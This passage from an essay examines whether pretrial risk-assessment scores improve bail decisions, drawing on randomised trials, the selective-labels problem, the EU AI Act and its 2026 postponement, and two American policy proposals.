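A randomised trial gives the clearest answer. In the Manhattan Bail Project of the early 1960s, staff interviewed defendants, picked out those with strong ties to the community, and recommended release for a randomly chosen half of them. Judges released about 60% of that half and about 15% of the other half. Over three years, the project helped about 3,500 people get out of jail before trial, and about 98% returned to court. The experiment could only benefit, not harm, the defendants who took part, but it put potential victims at risk without asking them.

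Researchers can also randomise whether judges see a defendant's score, and leave each decision to the judge. This can show whether the score improves decisions, though not how many detainees would have offended. Suppose judges see the score for 1,000 randomly chosen defendants but not for another 1,000, and release 700 in each group.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Released and rearrested** | 105 | 85 |
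| **Released and not rearrested** | 595 | 615 |

Because random assignment made the groups similar, about the same number of people in each would have offended if released. With the score, judges therefore released about 20 more people who would not have offended and detained about 20 more who would have. We can work this out without knowing how many people were needlessly detained in either group.

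### What happened when judges got the scores

Dane County, Wisconsin, began such a trial of the PSA in 2017, giving judges the report in a randomly chosen half of the cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year and found that the report had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It may have led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores, but the evidence was only suggestive.

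Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the logic of the table above in a further analysis, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They found that the PSA did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail, and that following the algorithm alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. This is the best evidence so far because it deals with selective labels directly, but it covers only one county and one tool, and the trial was too small to rule out modest benefits.

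Earlier studies without randomisation found something similar. Megan Stevenson (2018) used more than a million criminal cases to study a 2011 Kentucky law that made risk assessment compulsory in bail decisions. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have gone free immediately without paying bail, but only 29% did. The law slightly increased releases, but the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. After accounting for regional trends, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

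In Virginia, a sentencing tool was meant to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders who could most safely avoid prison. The state tried it in a few judicial circuits from 1997 and extended it statewide in 2002. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared people on either side of the cut-off, and also compared eligible with ineligible offenders before and after the change. They found that judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges tend to be lenient with young people, whom they consider less to blame, even though young people have high scores because they reoffend more often.

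This last finding makes it hard to say what counts as an error. A judge who releases a 19-year-old against the tool's advice may have misjudged the risk, or may have judged it correctly and had another reason for the release. A validation study that treats every decision against the tool's advice as a mistake will overstate what the tool could achieve.

Some judges do seem to add information. In a 2023 working paper on another court, Victoria Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but that the other 10% did better.

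These results weaken the case for adopting risk scores quickly. If the scores barely change outcomes in practice, a court loses very little by spending two years testing one first. Defenders of the tools could fairly blame judges who ignored good advice, but a jurisdiction that adopts a score will still depend on its current judges to use it.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to regulate such tools before they are used. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* describes it as essentially a product-safety law, which treats an AI system as something to make safe before it reaches the market.

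Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned some predictions of crime. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies only when someone markets or uses an AI system that predicts, solely from profiling or the person's traits, the risk that a particular person will commit a crime. The European Commission's *Recital 42* page bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on what they have done, not on what their address or debts suggest.

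Few court tools fall under the ban, because it doesn't cover assessments that also rely on verifiable facts linked to a crime. For example, the European Commission considers a police tool that scores young suspects after their arrest to be high-risk but lawful, since facts already connect the suspect with a crime. It also treats tools for parole and for predicting reoffending in criminal courts as high-risk.

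I find this distinction less convincing for bail than for parole. Unlike someone on parole, who has been convicted, a defendant asking for bail is still presumed innocent. The facts in the file concern the crime the police suspect them of, not the future crime the score predicts.

A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, document how the system works, make it keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. Public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system. With duties like these, the court in *Loomis* would at least have had more to rely on than a written warning.

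But the Act mostly leaves providers to decide whether they have met its requirements. The provider carries out an internal check, with no outside assessor, for every category of high-risk use except biometrics, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Even a provider of biometric systems can choose the internal check if it has fully applied the official standards. The reason given in Recital 125 is that professional certifiers have experience with product safety, while the risks here are of a different kind, so outside assessment should stay limited at first. The Commission can extend outside assessment later if internal checks prove ineffective and enough assessors are available.

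There was a practical case in 2024 for letting makers assess their own recidivism scores, since hardly anyone knew how to audit one. Still, it is odd that Europe generally requires an outside assessor for an X-ray program, because it is a medical device, but not for a bail score. Doctors will eventually discover many of the X-ray program's mistakes, whereas nobody discovers the bail score's worst ones. The score's maker could also report good accuracy on released defendants without ever mentioning those who were detained.

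The Act may not cover some simple tools. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs, and a fixed table of points like the PSA arguably doesn't infer anything. But the selective-labels problem is the same whether a court uses a neural network or adds up the points by hand.

### The postponement

The main duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them when it came into force six days before that date.

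| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| **2 February 2025** | The original bans, including the one on predicting crime from profiling alone |
| **2 December 2027** | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recidivism scores (16 months late) |
| **2 August 2028** | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (12 months late) |
| **2 August 2030** | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use |

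Systems already in use get even more time. A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a system into service before the relevant date can keep supplying units of the same type and model with no new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This exemption has no end date for private users, but for courts it ends in August 2030, a deadline already in the 2024 Act. A court that starts using a risk score on 1 December 2027 could therefore use it for 32 months before the duties apply.

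This treatment gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, but the court in *Loomis* warned that risk scores need constant monitoring and re-norming as populations change. A provider that finds a bias in its score may hesitate to correct it if the correction would count as a significant change and trigger the full set of duties.

It may also be hard to decide which systems share a "type and model". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* argues that the Act gives no auditable test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same system. If a company sells a risk score to courts in Lyon and Lille with a different cut-off for each, whether the second court's version is exempt could depend on how the company describes it.

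Supporters of the delay say that companies can't comply with standards that don't exist. The European Parliament and Council cite late standards, missing guidance and national authorities that governments had not yet set up, and argue that keeping the old date would have raised costs without good reason. The European Commission was supposed to explain by February 2026 which systems count as high-risk, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were still out for consultation in May.

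ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that large technology companies lobbied for more time and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, thought too much regulation was holding back industrial AI. Some civil society groups saw the reform as a retreat from hard-won rights, but Raposo thought it changed too little.

The supporters are right about the parts of the Act that depend on standards. An assessment against an unfinished standard would mean little, and a rushed one could do harm by making untested tools look official. Their argument is much weaker for the other duties, which the amendment also postponed. A court doesn't need a European technical standard to name the person responsible for a score, keep a log of how judges used it, or write down which groups it might hurt.

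It even postponed the rule that classifies a system as high-risk. Until that rule takes effect, duties elsewhere in the Act that cover only high-risk systems, such as reporting serious incidents, arguably apply to no system at all. Data protection law still restricts fully automated decisions by police and criminal courts, and the ban on profiling-based predictions still applies. But lawmakers could have kept the original date for governance and delayed only the proof.

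### Two American proposals

The United States has nothing comparable in force, but two organisations have proposed rules for its courts and police. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) is a step-by-step guide for agencies considering an AI tool. A former chief justice of Texas led the task force of technologists, police, civil rights advocates and formerly incarcerated people that produced it.

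An agency first states the problem it wants to solve and explains why an alternative to AI wouldn't work. It then rules out unacceptable uses, such as a system that decides on detention without allowing substantial human review. If a wrong output could lead to wrongful detention, the agency should have independent experts test the tool instead of relying on the vendor. The contract should set enforceable performance standards and give the agency the right to audit the system and to end the agreement. After that, the agency reassesses the tool at least once a year.

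The right to end the contract may be the most valuable item. It lets a county stop using the tool without waiting for a legislature, and the county can ask for this right before signing, when it has the most bargaining power.

The guide asks agencies to establish whether a tool "demonstrably" outperforms the alternatives, but they can't do this with ordinary court records. An independent expert who has data only on released defendants can't do it any better than the vendor can, and a yearly reassessment based on the same data would repeat the omission. The guide is also voluntary and tells users to adapt it as they see fit. The Council on Criminal Justice itself leaves open how a small agency would find the necessary expertise.

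*A Line in the Sand*, a policy brief by Adler, Antoine and Varshney from the Center for Justice Innovation, calls for a moratorium on any AI in the criminal legal system that would affect people's liberty or pose a substantial risk of harm. This would allow time to decide whether AI should be used in these ways at all. The moratorium would rule out AI in decisions about detention or release, but still allow it to summarise case notes or help a case manager find housing for a client. The brief urges caution even about small pilots, because people in custody are so vulnerable.

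The moratorium fits the evidence better in one respect, because it doesn't assume that validation will work. But the brief calls pretrial risk assessment an "earlier technology" and doesn't make clear whether courts would have to stop using the scores they already have. If they did, judges would go back to unaided decisions or to cash bail, which keeps people in jail because they can't pay it. Nobody has ever certified those practices either, and their errors are hidden in the same way.

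A pause also produces no evidence by itself. Adler and colleagues recommend simulating a tool on representative data before any use. This is sensible for software that summarises documents, but simulating a bail score would require outcomes that the records don't contain. If a moratorium also forbids every pilot, its supporters will have learned nothing more about the score by the end of the ban.

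The two proposals could be combined fairly easily. A jurisdiction could ban using a score as a reason to detain anyone, and lift the ban only if independent evaluators show that the score improves decisions and explain how they accounted for jailed defendants. The ban would stay in place if the evaluators had studied only released defendants. The Council's contract terms and yearly reviews would apply from the first day of any trial of the score.

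### May a court experiment with liberty?

The most fundamental argument for the moratorium is that nobody may risk a person's liberty on an experiment. Defendants haven't consented to the experiment and can't withdraw from it, and the state owes them a decision about their own case.

A judge who sets bail after a hearing of a few minutes is also experimenting on the defendant without consent, because the judge's prediction is untested. Defenders of risk assessment tools usually point this out, and they are right that current practice shouldn't be presumed safe. But that doesn't justify adding a second unproven method, which could jail people by mistake in new ways.

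I think the objection is decisive against trials in which a score can lead to jail for someone who would otherwise have gone free. It is much weaker against a trial that can only lead to more releases, like the Manhattan Bail Project, because each defendant gets either the ordinary decision or a better one.

The EU's AI Act comes close to this rule. Its Article 60 generally requires informed consent for tests in real conditions. Law enforcement may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then neither the test nor its result may have any negative effect on the person.

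A court could have its judges decide as usual, then identify the defendants whom they would detain but the score rates as low-risk. After excluding anyone accused of serious violence, it would release a randomly chosen half. If it released 30 people and the police rearrested 5, the rearrest rate would be about 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35%. With 300 releases and 50 rearrests, the interval would narrow to about 13% to 21%. The court could then compare the rearrest rate with the 15% among the people it already releases.

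Some of those 50 arrests would involve victims, and neither the victims nor the defendants would have consented. A legislature, not a vendor or a single judge, should decide whether the evidence justifies that harm. The court could reduce the harm by sending text reminders about court dates and by starting with defendants whose most likely failure is missing a hearing. An outside committee should see the results as they arrive and be able to halt the trial.

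Even a successful trial of this kind would support only part of what courts use scores for. It could show that people with low scores are safe to release, but not that people with high scores are dangerous enough to jail, because nobody would have released them to find out.
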